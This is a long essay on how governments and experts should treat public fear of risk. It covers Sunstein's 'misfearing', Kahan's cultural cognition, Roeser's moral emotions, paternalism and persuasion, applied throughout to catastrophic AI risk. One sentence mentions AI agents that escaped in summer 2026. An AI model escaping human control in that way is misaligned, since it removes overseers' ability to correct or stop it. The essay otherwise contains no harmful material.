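Sandman trusts experts on hazard and the public on outrage, but outrage can change what people believe about the hazard. The neighbours of the secretly planned incinerator he describes came to believe that it would make them ill. Officials then have to decide whether that belief is an error they may ignore or whether it expresses something they ought to weigh. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that such fears are mostly errors. In 2006, a critical review of the book in the *Harvard Law Review* drew a reply from Sunstein, and two of the reviewers answered with a short rejoinder.

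### Sunstein's case that fear is often a mistake

Sunstein attributes misplaced fear to bounded rationality. People have limited time, knowledge and attention, so they judge most risks by mental shortcuts (heuristics) instead of working through the evidence. These shortcuts are usually good enough, but they go wrong in predictable ways.

The most important heuristic for risk is availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *The Laws of Fear*, an essay that preceded the book, Sunstein (2001) borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to think that a page of text will contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as their second-last letter, because "ing" words are easier to think of. That is impossible, since every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position.

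Sunstein's essay reviews the work of Paul Slovic, a psychologist who had shown how relying on memory distorts judgements of danger. In one study, Slovic told participants that car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. They guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and too low for stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade. Sunstein grants that a person with little information may do well to rely on memory, but the resulting beliefs can still be badly wrong.

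Fear also spreads from person to person. A vivid event gets people talking, which makes it more vivid and gets more people talking. Each may take the others' alarm as evidence, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Sunstein calls this a cascade, and he faults Slovic for paying it too little attention. Politicians respond to the alarm. The EPA noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's ranking of environmental problems rather than its experts' ranking.

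Sunstein concludes that policy should usually follow the evidence about a danger, however frightened people are. He would give more authority to experts who are shielded from politics and use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected gains and losses in monetary terms.

Bounded rationality could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI. Films and the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 make loss of control easy to picture, which should raise people's estimates. But nobody remembers a human extinction, and Slovic found that people can grow complacent about dangers they can't easily call to mind. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely moved between March and September 2026. That is some evidence against the simple view that vivid events drive opinion, though the question was not about catastrophe.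 Citing the availability heuristic explains how the public could be wrong, but experts still have to show that it is.

### The reply that people fear what offends their worldview

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, wrote the review *Fear of Democracy* (2005) with Donald Braman, John Gastil and Slovic, whose data Sunstein had used to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that Sunstein left out cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their worldview. The theory sorts worldviews by whether people think individuals or the community should solve society's problems, and whether they think society should have firm ranks. Someone who favours individual enterprise and respects rank tends to think industry is safe, because a serious danger would justify regulation and cast doubt on the people in charge. An egalitarian who already blames industry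 for inequality will find the same evidence alarming.

The theory explains why citizens disagree mainly with one another on climate change, guns and nuclear power. Bounded rationality explains this poorly, because if people erred only by relying on mental shortcuts, most of them should make the same errors. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, cite a Pew survey in which 79% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity is warming the planet. Yet conservatives are closer than liberals to scientific opinion on the safety of nuclear power. This counts against a reply Sunstein could make, that one side thinks less carefully, since that side should then be further from the experts on every issue.

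Kahan and colleagues conclude that if a fear expresses a view about what a good society looks like, officials who overrule it with cost-benefit analysis are not only correcting a factual mistake but also detaching the law from citizens' views of what their society should be.

The reviewers then offer Sunstein a defence he had not made. Perhaps the law should avoid taking sides between ways of life, and discussing risks in terms of costs and deaths lets a government regulate guns or reactors without declaring whose values have won. In a blog post, Balkinization's *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan suggested that this might be the decisive defence of the book, if there is one. It is a good argument for avoiding conflict, but it abandons Sunstein's claim that the public's fears are mere errors. It also misleads the people who lose, who hear that the figures did not support them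 when officials in fact set their objection aside.

### Sunstein's answer and the rejoinder

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, accepts that culture shapes fear but denies that this makes fear any less of a mistake. He uses "misfearing" for both being afraid where there is no significant danger and neglecting a serious one. He argues that cultural differences arise mostly because people take cues from what others believe, or seem to believe, and let their moral and political commitments sway their judgement of facts. He counts both as products of bounded rationality. He concedes that officials who neglect people's values behave undemocratically, but says it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan quotes this line in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), which looks back at the debate.

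Vaccination shows how the distinction between values and errors is supposed to work. A man who opposes compulsory vaccination because he thinks the state should have no say over his body is stating a value, and a democracy should weigh it. If he opposes it because he thinks the vaccine causes a disease it does not cause, he has made an error. Sunstein would say that it remains an error even if everyone the man respects believes it too.

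In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that a real commitment to democracy forbids officials to dismiss the public's perceptions as products of bounded rationality. They deny that the known biases of bounded rationality can explain cultural cognition. They treat whether beliefs that come from cultural cognition should guide the law as a separate question, and answer "sometimes". They admit some ambivalence about when such beliefs deserve respect, and say they overstated their position if they seemed to want respect for all of them, however misguided.

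After these concessions, the two sides were much closer than the tone of the original review suggests. Sunstein had never denied that values count, and Kahan and Slovic no longer appeared to claim that every deeply rooted fear should count. They still disagreed about whether culture leads people into error because they reason too little.

### Do people who think harder agree more?

Kahan spent the next ten years testing whether fear came from lazy thinking. If it did, people who are inclined to reason carefully, or are good with numbers, should agree more with the experts and with one another. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, survey after survey found the opposite on contested risks, with the most reflective people the most divided over climate change, fracking (extracting gas by fracturing rock) and carrying concealed handguns.

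Christiansen and Hallsson describe an experiment that shows how this can happen. Participants read the results of an invented trial of a skin cream and had to say whether the cream worked. Suppose 200 people who used it got better and 100 got worse, while 80 people who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. The 200 is easy to notice, but only 67% of the users improved, compared with 80% of the non-users, so the cream seems to have done harm. Fewer than half of the participants solved the problem. Those who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics.

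Other participants saw the same kind of table about gun control and crime in different cities. When the figures showed that gun control had reduced crime, liberals tended to get the answer right, and skill with numbers helped them a great deal. Conservatives did badly regardless of skill. When the figures showed that crime had risen, the pattern reversed. People seem to have checked the arithmetic carefully only when they disliked the obvious answer.

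These results count against Sunstein's diagnosis, at least for issues that have come to signal political identity, but they weaken his conclusion much less. A highly numerate conservative who misreads the table is still mistaken, and it is hard to see why a false belief should gain authority because the person who holds it worked hard to protect it.

Many risks have never become markers of political identity. Americans do not divide by worldview over artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones, and on those topics people who know more science do agree more with scientists, as bounded rationality predicts. So an expert facing a frightened public needs to know whether the issue has become tied to political identity. A clear explanation should help on sweeteners, but on guns it may give both sides better arguments for what they already believe.

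AI seems to lie in between. Polls show much smaller partisan gaps on AI than on climate change, though the climate figures compare only the ends of the two parties. This could change. Christiansen and Hallsson note that global warming was not especially divisive in the early 1990s, and that the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, became a cultural issue only after its manufacturer made a series of missteps. If AI goes the same way, experts will probably find it much harder to persuade people, so it matters a good deal how AI companies and campaigners behave now.

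### What if the experts do not agree on the facts?

Under Sunstein's rule, people's values count but their errors don't. Christiansen and Hallsson point out that this leaves much of what people think unclassified. Often the evidence is compatible with several answers, and the right policy depends on which of them is true. Scientists can say which answers the evidence permits, but science does not determine which of those a government should act on.

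This matters more for AI than for almost any risk considered in the *Harvard Law Review* discussion. Some computer scientists regard superintelligence as a fairy tale, and others expect it to kill everyone. A citizen who adopts a high estimate from within that range may be wrong. But nobody can show her that she is, as they could show a man that his vaccine does not cause the disease he fears, so Sunstein's rule does not allow officials to ignore her.

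Even when the facts are settled, it is hard to tell which policy people's values support. Christiansen and Hallsson suggest that a democracy should respond to the preferences people would have if they believed the facts. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so cost-benefit analysts estimate them from what people will pay to avoid a risk, or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. The biases that distort fear can distort these estimates too. Some survey respondents refuse to name a price, or answer with zero or an absurdly large sum, because they object to pricing the thing at all. Analysts typically discard such answers. The teacher who wrote to the AI researcher might well refuse to say how much money would compensate her for a risk to her pupils' lives, and analysts would then exclude the person with the strongest objection.

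### Roeser's claim that emotions can notice what numbers miss

The *Harvard Law Review* exchange was about beliefs and values, but much of what officials hear at a public meeting is anger and fear. Slovic's own research shows that such feelings strongly influence how people perceive risk, yet he wants analysis to correct them. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks this makes his defence of the public confused. In an article for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, she observes that scholars credit lay people with noticing ethical matters that experts overlook, such as fairness and autonomy, and then treat the emotions behind those perceptions as irrational.

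Roeser argues that people notice ethical matters through their emotions. She rejects the common picture of the mind as a fast, emotional system supervised by a slow, rational one, and holds that an emotion can be both a feeling and a judgement. Indignation can help us notice that someone is imposing a risk on us against our will, and sympathy can help us notice that the burdens fall unfairly. Fear can point to a threat to our well-being, but enthusiasm for a technology can point to its real benefits, so not all emotions count against it.

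She cites the neuropsychologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who lost the capacity for emotion through brain damage. Their IQ was unaffected, but they could no longer make sensible practical and moral judgements, and in a gambling experiment they took enormous risks without hesitation. This is good evidence that people need emotions to judge well, but it doesn't show that any particular emotion is accurate, just as needing eyes to see doesn't rule out optical illusions.

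Roeser describes two ways governments mishandle public emotion. In one, the technocratic pitfall, they ignore it and follow the experts. *An emotional deliberation approach to risk* (Roeser and Pesch, 2016) describes how two Dutch ministers went to Barendrecht to discuss a plan to store captured carbon dioxide there. They opened the meeting by telling the audience that its views did not really matter because the decision had already been made. The audience was furious, the government eventually withdrew the plan, and the region of Groningen later refused a similar one.

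The populist pitfall is to give way to the public's emotion and end the discussion there. Roeser's example is Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which she says the government took without any public debate. The example is weaker than she suggests, because Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades and had passed a law in 2002 to phase it out. The pitfall is still real, because a government that bans whatever frightens people, without finding out what they object to, may ban the wrong thing.

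Her alternative is emotional deliberation, in which participants start from what they feel and ask what moral concern lies behind it. Someone who is angry about a reactor might turn out to be angry about leaving radioactive waste to future generations, and the group can then discuss that. Participants also consider under what circumstances a technology would be acceptable. In slides from a talk, Roeser (2019) proposes that experts and lay people develop scenarios for morally acceptable technologies together, considering both technical expertise and moral concerns. She expects people to make concessions more readily once others have taken them seriously. Barendrecht shows how contempt can harm a debate, but not how well her method would have worked there.

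In a talk at a conference hosted by KIT (2021), a university in Karlsruhe, Roeser applied the idea to AI. She argued that deciding which tasks to give to machines and which to keep for humans requires attention to emotions.

### Can we trust emotions about something this abstract?

In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser (2020) replies to three philosophers who reviewed her book on the subject. One of them, Madeleine Hayenhjelm, accepts that emotions help us judge a situation in front of us, but objects that decisions about risk are seldom like that. The harm has not happened, the victims may be unknown, and we respond to a description, so whoever writes it has already influenced what will move us. Roeser answers that emotions can and should play a part in thinking about complex and distant situations, and that reasoning is also less reliable there.

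Hayenhjelm's objection seems especially strong for AI. Nobody has seen a loss of control over AI, so readers' feelings about it will depend on whether the writer describes dying children or a cure for cancer. Indignation about not being consulted is better founded, because people are already being left out of decisions about AI.

Hayenhjelm also asks how we could tell a correct emotion from a biased one without some independent standard of right and wrong. Roeser replies that moral truths are the standard, and that we have several ways of accessing them. We need observation and science to get the facts right, logic to keep our arguments consistent, and emotion to see what matters. Each can go wrong, so we should test our reactions against other people's. She also warns that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement, because it hides our fallibility from us.

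This answer is only partly satisfying. Roeser says that a racist can reason coherently from the false premise that people are not equal, and that compassion might sway him where argument fails. But the racist probably also feels other strong emotions, such as indignation at the people he despises. We need a reason to trust his compassion over his indignation here, and the emotions alone don't provide one.

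Sven Nyholm's *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (2020) questions whether Roeser needs the controversial claim that moral truths exist independently of what anyone believes. She wants to keep it, but agrees that readers can accept the rest of her view without it. Steffen Steinert raises the more practical worry that shared anger has fed hatred and exclusion as well as reform. He asks how people could cultivate their emotions and in what settings emotions do good. Roeser suggests reflecting on one's own feelings, deliberating with others, engaging with art and making moral education part of every subject in school. These are reasonable suggestions, but they would take years, and changes to schooling would not reach the adults who are frightened of AI today.

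Roeser's replies amount to a modest position: a public emotion gives officials a reason to look for a moral problem but does not prove that there is one. Hayenhjelm objects that a single expert with good moral judgement could look for the problem, so the case for including lay people would have to rest on democracy instead. Roeser accepts this in theory but says that in practice everyone needs other perspectives, and that experts who rely on numbers are likely to miss things.

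### Splitting one complaint into three claims

Suppose the teacher writes again to complain that "companies are gambling with our lives without asking us." Her sentence contains at least three claims, and evidence bears on each differently.

| Claim | What evidence could correct | What evidence cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability: AI could well kill us. | A false belief behind her estimate, such as that all experts expect extinction | How small a chance would be small enough |
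| Consent: nobody asked us. | A mistake about whether any public body had a say | Whether companies need permission from the people they endanger |
| Trust: the people in charge are not careful enough. | A mistake about whether a company tested its systems, reported accidents and kept its promises | How much proof a company owes the public before it goes ahead |

Sunstein's rule applies fairly well to the middle column, and Kahan's and Roeser's arguments apply fairly well to the right-hand column. A researcher who knows that the teacher has a fact wrong should say so, but correcting the teacher's estimate may not change what she wants.

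Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, and the researcher persuades her that it is 1%. If she thinks extinction would be L times as bad as the benefits of going ahead are good, and simply weighs one against the other, she will object whenever

p × L > 1, that is, whenever p > 1/L.

If L is 20, her threshold is 5%, and correcting her estimate from 20% to 1% changes her mind. If L is 1,000, her threshold is 0.1%, and she will still want the companies to stop after the correction. The researcher can't tell from her demand alone which case applies, and has to ask her whether she would still want the companies to stop if the chance were 1%.

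The claims also depend on one another. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk every day, and hardly anyone thinks they need the pedestrians' permission. If the danger from AI were one in a trillion, the complaint about consent would lose most of its force. But the probability only has to be high enough to matter, and 1% surely is when everyone's life is at stake.

Trust is harder to separate from her estimate, because the teacher cannot measure the danger herself and her 20% must rest largely on whom she believes. If she thinks the companies play down their risks, she can reasonably give little weight to a company's reassuring estimate. An outside inspection of how the company behaves might do more to change her mind than another argument about the odds, even if the inspector never mentions extinction.

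Facts and values are also hard to separate in the word "gambling." Roeser and Pesch cite the view that risk is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Gambling" is even thicker. It implies that the outcome is uncertain, that the gambler hopes to gain, and that a responsible person wouldn't do it. A researcher who answers that the odds are quite good has addressed only part of what the word implies.

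If Kahan is right, the teacher may not be able to make the split herself. Someone who already dislikes large companies will tend to judge the danger high, the lack of consent outrageous and the managers untrustworthy, and may not know which judgement came first. One test is to ask whether she would still object if everyone agreed that the danger was negligible. Christiansen and Hallsson argue that we should be suspicious when someone would demand that a risk be regulated whatever the facts about it. For AI this suspicion will often be unfair, since she may also object to job losses or to a few companies holding so much power, but she would have to argue for those complaints separately.

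### If both sides are partly right

Sunstein is right that a false belief is not a reason for policy, even if many people hold it or it fits their way of life. This applies to misplaced calm as well as baseless panic. The German public in the study by Brauner and colleagues thought criminal misuse of AI less likely than the academics did. If the academics are right, the public's calm about such misuse is not a reason for policy either.

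Kahan, Slovic and Roeser are right that a fear can contain a sound objection even when the estimate attached to it is wrong, so correcting the estimate does not answer the objection. Where the evidence permits a wide range of estimates, as it does for catastrophic AI risk, experts also have no special authority to decide how much risk society should accept. They can explain why an estimate of 20% looks too high to them, but the public has as much right as they do to judge whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is tolerable.

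If governments do what people currently demand, they act on people's mistakes, but if they refuse, they may override values that people would still hold after those mistakes were corrected. Polls of current opinion can't show what people would want if their beliefs changed. The best way to find out is to let people hear the evidence, question it and change their minds, which is roughly what both Kahan and Roeser recommend and what citizens' panels try to do. Sunstein should have little objection, provided the evidence is good. With AI, though, somebody has to choose which experts present the evidence, and a panel that hears only from those who put the risk near zero may well reach a different verdict from one that hears only from those who put it above 10%.

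## Is it paternalistic to persuade citizens to reason as experts do?

An expert who presents evidence to a citizens' panel might also teach its members to judge risks by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm and comparing the results. A member who arrived angry that nobody had asked her permission might leave believing that permission is irrelevant because the calculation doesn't include it. She may have learned something, or the expert may only have replaced her way of judging with another. If the expert did this for the member's own good, critics could call it paternalistic.

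### What makes an act paternalistic

According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit that person. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety meets all three conditions, and so does hiding a diagnosis to spare a patient distress. *Internal and External Paternalism* broadens the first condition to include interference with how someone makes decisions. That version suits a dispute about experts, who mostly affect what people think rather than what they are free to do.

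Epistemic paternalism is interfering with how people inquire, without their consent, to make their beliefs more accurate. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, takes the standard example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a judge keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors tend to give them too much weight.

Joshi does not count every omission by experts as interference. Someone who summarises a long study and highlights the main points is helping the reader. But if the research supports two claims, and scientists publicise only one because the other might keep people from accepting a true conclusion, they are treating the public as the judge treats the jury. Joshi's remedy is a representative summary, with the rest of the evidence easy enough to find. He admits there are grey areas, such as a finding that appears only in footnote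 38.

### The charge, premise by premise

The case against teaching citizens to reason like experts can be set out as follows.

1. Experts judge a risk by multiplying its probability by its harm, and this method contains value choices that reasonable people can reject.
2. Citizens have not agreed to those choices.
3. Experts who train or steer citizens into the method, for the citizens' own good, replace the citizens' judgement with their own.
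4. It is therefore paternalistic to do so.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of different authors. Roeser comes close to the first premise when she complains, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* and elsewhere, that experts overlook fairness and autonomy. In *The Philosophers' Magazine* she reports a strong consensus among risk scholars that risk assessments should include such considerations. But this does not imply that teaching citizens about expected harm is paternalistic. That step requires something like the view of George Tsai, a philosopher Joshi discusses, that even good arguments can intrude on a person's thinking.

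The first premise is true of the multiplication. Suppose two experts agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. One counts only the 8 billion people alive today and gets 80 million expected deaths. The other also counts 100 billion people who would otherwise be born, and gets 1.08 billion expected lives lost. The second figure is more than thirteen times the first solely because of an ethical view about future people. A third expert might refuse to multiply, believing that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without permission, whatever the expected result.

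The premise is much less true of the probabilities. If the teacher who wrote to the AI researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction within ten years and a 10% chance within fifty, she has made a mistake whatever her values are, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within fifty. In *What is the point of exchanging reasons?*, a Newton Gateway handout, the philosopher Rowan Cruft warns against drawing this line too sharply, since expertise includes evaluative judgements about, for example, what makes a good theory. An AI researcher makes such a judgement when deciding how much weight to give an untested argument about superintelligence, though it is still a judgement about evidence.

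The second premise is also mostly true, since hardly anyone has had the chance to vote on whether expected deaths should decide AI policy. But people can consent to a particular conversation. By writing to the researcher, the teacher agreed to hear what the researcher thinks, but not to let the researcher leave out whatever might upset her.

Some philosophers require only hypothetical consent, and would allow paternalism that everyone would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. Most people would probably agree to rules of evidence in criminal trials. But it is hard to believe they would let AI researchers filter the evidence about AI, when those researchers disagree widely and some work for AI companies.

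The third premise is the weakest. Cruft distinguishes between moving people by physical force, by threats or tricks, and by offering them the same reason that moves you. A mathematician who shows someone a proof does the last of these. The other person can check each step and reject the conclusion if one fails, so the mathematician has not replaced their judgement. An expert does much the same when she explains expected deaths to a panel, tells the members why some people reject the method, and leaves the decision to them.

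Tsai's example shows that giving reasons can be paternalistic. A father wants his daughter to study law, though she would prefer philosophy, and he overwhelms her with arguments for law because he does not trust her to decide well. Even if every argument is sound, he is intruding on her decision. An AI researcher is less able to do this to a stranger, who can stop reading, but could come close with a compulsory course in which people lose marks for caring about consent.

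Training can also make people harder to steer. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) recommends that governments teach critical thinking so that people can recognise reliable information. Someone who understands expected harm well enough to see what it leaves out can argue better with the expert who taught it to her.

The charge of paternalism therefore fails against experts who openly offer a method and its drawbacks, but it has some force against those who present value choices as if they were part of the mathematics. An expert does this by saying that the only rational response to AI is to worry in proportion to expected deaths. A listener who is not confident with numbers may not realise that she can disagree.

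The researcher's 1% may rest on years of working with AI systems, experience that the researcher cannot convey in a letter. The teacher then has to take the figure largely on trust, so her reason for accepting it differs from the researcher's. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023), an article in the Cambridge mathematics magazine *Plus*, offers a partial answer. In it, the statistician David Spiegelhalter says that most people will take information on trust, but those who know a lot about the subject should be able to check the working. This serves people well when there is a calculation to check, but estimates of extinction often have little working behind them, which an honest expert would acknowledge.

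### Errors of fact and harm to others

Defenders of correction also reply that telling people they have a fact wrong does not override their values. Sunstein draws a similar line between values and errors, and Dworkin distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not a man who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

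Dworkin's example also shows a limit to this reply. Restraining the first man is still paternalism, even if it is easy to justify, whereas shouting that he will fall is not. So some ways of correcting the teacher's error can still be paternalistic. If the researcher truthfully tells her that most experts put the chance below 20%, he or she has only given her information. Hiding a worrying study to bring her estimate down would be interference, even if it made her estimate more accurate.

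The last reply concerns people who endanger others. Under Dworkin's third condition, an act is paternalistic only if its sole purpose is to benefit the person interfered with. Someone who persuades a drunk man not to drive is mainly protecting other road users. Nearly anyone who tries to persuade a voter about AI policy could claim a similar purpose, because a voter who helps to speed AI up or slow it down affects everyone else. Her support for speed puts others at risk if AI is dangerous, and her support for delay puts them at risk if AI would soon cure diseases.

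This removes the charge of paternalism, but it does not make the persuasion acceptable, because lying to protect third parties is still lying. An AI company that plays down a danger to protect its sales is not paternalistic either, but its conduct is worse than that of someone who meant well.

Oxman and colleagues, who work on public health, accept that persuasion is sometimes justified. They think the case for it grows stronger as the risk and the possible harm to others increase, and weaker as the balance of advantages and disadvantages becomes more uncertain. These tests conflict for catastrophic AI risk, because the harm would fall on everyone but experts' estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of thousands. They allow persuasion despite serious uncertainty when a credible threat is urgent, provided that the persuader acknowledges the uncertainty, does not distort the evidence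 and publishes the justification. These conditions rule out most of the methods that make persuasion objectionable.

### Why managing one belief can damage others

Joshi sets aside the complaint that epistemic paternalism violates people's autonomy. He argues that it often fails at its own aim of improving people's beliefs, because it can make them less accurate overall. What it is rational to believe depends on all of a person's evidence, and one piece of evidence can bear on many questions. Withholding it to improve one belief may therefore make another less accurate. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, by analogy with a factory whose pollution harms people who neither made nor bought its products.

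He illustrates it with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. He also knows that Scarlett, Green's former wife, left the mansion that evening, but he does not tell Peacock, who would make too much of it. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth was the killer. Unlike Mustard, though, she also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If he had told her that Scarlett was there, she would have worked out that Scarlett was part of Wadsworth's insurance fraud. If the authorities then convict the innocent Mrs White because Peacock had nothing to tell them, Mustard is partly responsible.

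The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the researcher has read an inspection report showing that an AI company ignored safety warnings from its own staff. The researcher thinks this hardly affects the chance of extinction, expects the teacher to overreact, and leaves it out of the reply. The teacher's estimate of that chance falls from 20% to 1%, which is an improvement if the researcher is right. But she also sits on the committee that buys software for her school, and the same company is bidding. She has heard that one of its products gave pupils bad advice, which the company blamed on a one-off fault. She would have doubted that excuse if she had known about the inspection report, but she doesn't, and she votes for the purchase.

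To avoid this, the researcher would have needed to know:

- that the chance of extinction really is about 1%;
- how much the inspection report should change that figure, and how far the teacher would misjudge it;
- what else the teacher knew about the company and what she was about to decide;
- how the report bears on the choice of software for children, which is outside the researcher's field.

The researcher could learn some of this by talking to one teacher, but nobody could learn it about a million readers of a newspaper article, who all know different things.

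Joshi thinks this puts experts in a dilemma. Experts who stay within their own field can't foresee spillovers into other fields, but if they try to, they make judgements they aren't qualified to make, as the chemist Linus Pauling did when he claimed that vitamin C could cure cancer. Even a broad view of politics or economics may not resolve the dilemma. Joshi cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts in geopolitics predicted events no better than lay people, and that the better forecasters were humbler about their predictions. Joshi concludes that the people most tempted to manage public belief may be the least qualified to do it. He also cites research suggesting that people who are more active in politics misjudge their opponents' views more, so campaigners may understand their audience less well than they think.

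One objection is that spillovers can be good. If the teacher was about to reject an excellent product out of unreasonable suspicion, the researcher's silence would have helped her pupils. Joshi answers that people usually see roughly where evidence points, so withholding true evidence from them will usually do harm. This is plausible for the school's choice of software, where the teacher has relevant experience. It is less certain for the probability of an unprecedented event, where a reader might draw many wrong conclusions from one alarming fact. The argument shows that paternalists carry a heavy burden of proof, which is all Joshi claims.

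He does allow exceptions. A maths teacher can guide children through long division because she knows far more than they do and little else depends on it. A court can keep information from jurors because the verdict matters more than anything else they might have learned, and they can look up whatever they like afterwards. But managing the public's beliefs about AI would have to go on indefinitely, and people would probably lose trust in experts if they found out.

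Honest persuasion can also cause spillovers by distorting people's other beliefs. Joshi imagines a conservative who comes to accept climate science after hearing about the green jobs that climate laws would create, but who then wrongly believes that those laws cost almost nothing. Highlighting jobs is a choice of emphasis, which by Joshi's definition need not be interference. Campaigns that lead with AI's nearer harms carry the same risk.

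Joshi prefers a milder method that the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential pre-emption. The researcher would tell the teacher about the inspection report and explain that estimates of extinction risk already account for such failures. The teacher would then have the evidence she needs for the school's decision and guidance on how to read it. This works only if the estimates do account for such failures. A company could use the same method dishonestly by telling people that it has already dealt with every criticism they are about to hear.

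### Persuasion that looks like information

Persuasion that looks like information is sneaky, and this can make it wrong whatever its purpose. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2025) defines persuasion as giving reasons selectively to produce a particular belief or action. Informing someone means giving a balanced picture of the evidence, as the communicator sees it, and including what the other person would find relevant. This can include a recommendation, since people often want to know what an expert would do.

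Brown describes several techniques that public health bodies have used and that would also work in communication about AI risk. They leave out how small a benefit is, or quote a frightening total, such as all deaths from cancer, which doesn't show how much a screening test would help the reader. They also make findings sound more certain than they are.

Mismatched reporting, as Brown calls it, presents a benefit as a relative change in risk and a harm as an absolute risk. A leaflet might say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury, which makes the benefit look 250 times as large as the harm. But if 4 in 100 patients would have had a heart attack without the drug and 3 in 100 have one with it, the drug prevents one heart attack per 100 patients. That 1% reduction is only ten times the risk of liver injury. Similarly, if a safety rule lowered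 the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, a campaigner could say that it halves the risk, and a company could say that it reduces the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

Brown objects because listeners assume that a speaker will tell them whatever is relevant, so they draw conclusions from what is left out. If a doctor praises a treatment at length and mentions no drawbacks, the patient will conclude that it has none worth mentioning. A used-car salesman who did the same would mislead fewer people, because his customers expect a one-sided pitch. A letter on university paper is more like the doctor's advice, so an AI researcher who wants to persuade should make that aim obvious. When it is unclear what people expect, Brown thinks communicators should assume they expect balance.

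Like Oxman and colleagues, Brown thinks persuasion is easiest to justify when third parties could suffer large harms, though she offers this only as a possibility. Sneaky persuasion would need a stronger justification than open persuasion, because people who discover it have reason to distrust later messages too.

Cruft also thinks it matters how people reach their beliefs. If someone deceives you about the reasons for a belief, you will understand it badly and reason badly from it, which is close to Joshi's point about spillovers. Cruft adds that governments can force citizens to obey the law, which many theorists of democracy think is legitimate only if citizens have equal rights to take part in the discussion beforehand. If experts trick citizens into supporting an AI law, the discussion was not fair, even though the votes still count. He concedes that public debate is already far from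 this ideal, because some people can reach millions and falsehoods seem to spread faster than truths.

### Should experts inform and not persuade?

In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues, including Spiegelhalter, published five rules for communicating evidence in the journal *Nature*. The first is to inform, not persuade. The others are to offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and pre-empt misinformation. False balance means giving a weak view the same weight as a strong one, so experts can follow the rules without treating all opinions as equally well supported.

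Professional communicators often worry that admitting drawbacks will reduce the public's trust in them. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested this in two randomised experiments in the UK. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read a message adapted from the National Health Service website, which simply called the vaccines safe and effective. Others read a version rewritten to follow the five rules, with figures on side effects and a statement of what was still unknown.

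On average, the two groups trusted the information about equally (5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive message and 5.39 for the balanced one), and they were equally willing to be vaccinated. But people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced message more, and it made them less angry. Only the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive message slightly more trustworthy.

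In the second experiment, on nuclear power, participants trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly, at least immediately after reading. An AI campaigner who cares only about the next vote could reasonably prefer the persuasive version. The balanced messages differed from the persuasive ones in several ways at once, so the experiments can't show which of the five rules made the difference.

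*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* suggests a longer-term harm. About a third of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines, and most of this group thought key information had been missing. People can misjudge why they changed their minds, and these respondents were already hesitant. Still, anyone trying to reach the people who most distrust AI experts should take the result seriously, because those people are the most likely to notice what a message leaves out.

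Oxman and colleagues reject the first rule as a general requirement and regard both persuading and informing as reasonable goals. They point out that persuading and informing hardly differ when the evidence is overwhelming. A parent who reads a fair summary of the evidence on the measles vaccine will probably want it for her child. For breast cancer screening, where the benefits and harms are more closely balanced, a leaflet meant to raise attendance looks very different from one meant to help a woman decide. Catastrophic AI risk is more like screening, because a fair account of what experts believe would leave some readers alarmed and others calm. An expert who wants everyone to react the same way will therefore have to leave something out.

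### Is any presentation neutral?

The harder objection to the first rule is that nobody can follow it. In *Communicating (Existential) Risks Responsibly*, a talk at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk, Freeman (2019) pointed out that context, framing and graphics can make any number seem large or small, which gives the communicator a great deal of power over whether people care. Freeman, who ran the Cambridge centre where Spiegelhalter worked, asked whether unbiased communication is possible but did not claim that it is impossible. Dworkin reports that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler go further, arguing that any way of arranging choices makes some of them more likely, so somebody has to choose an arrangement.

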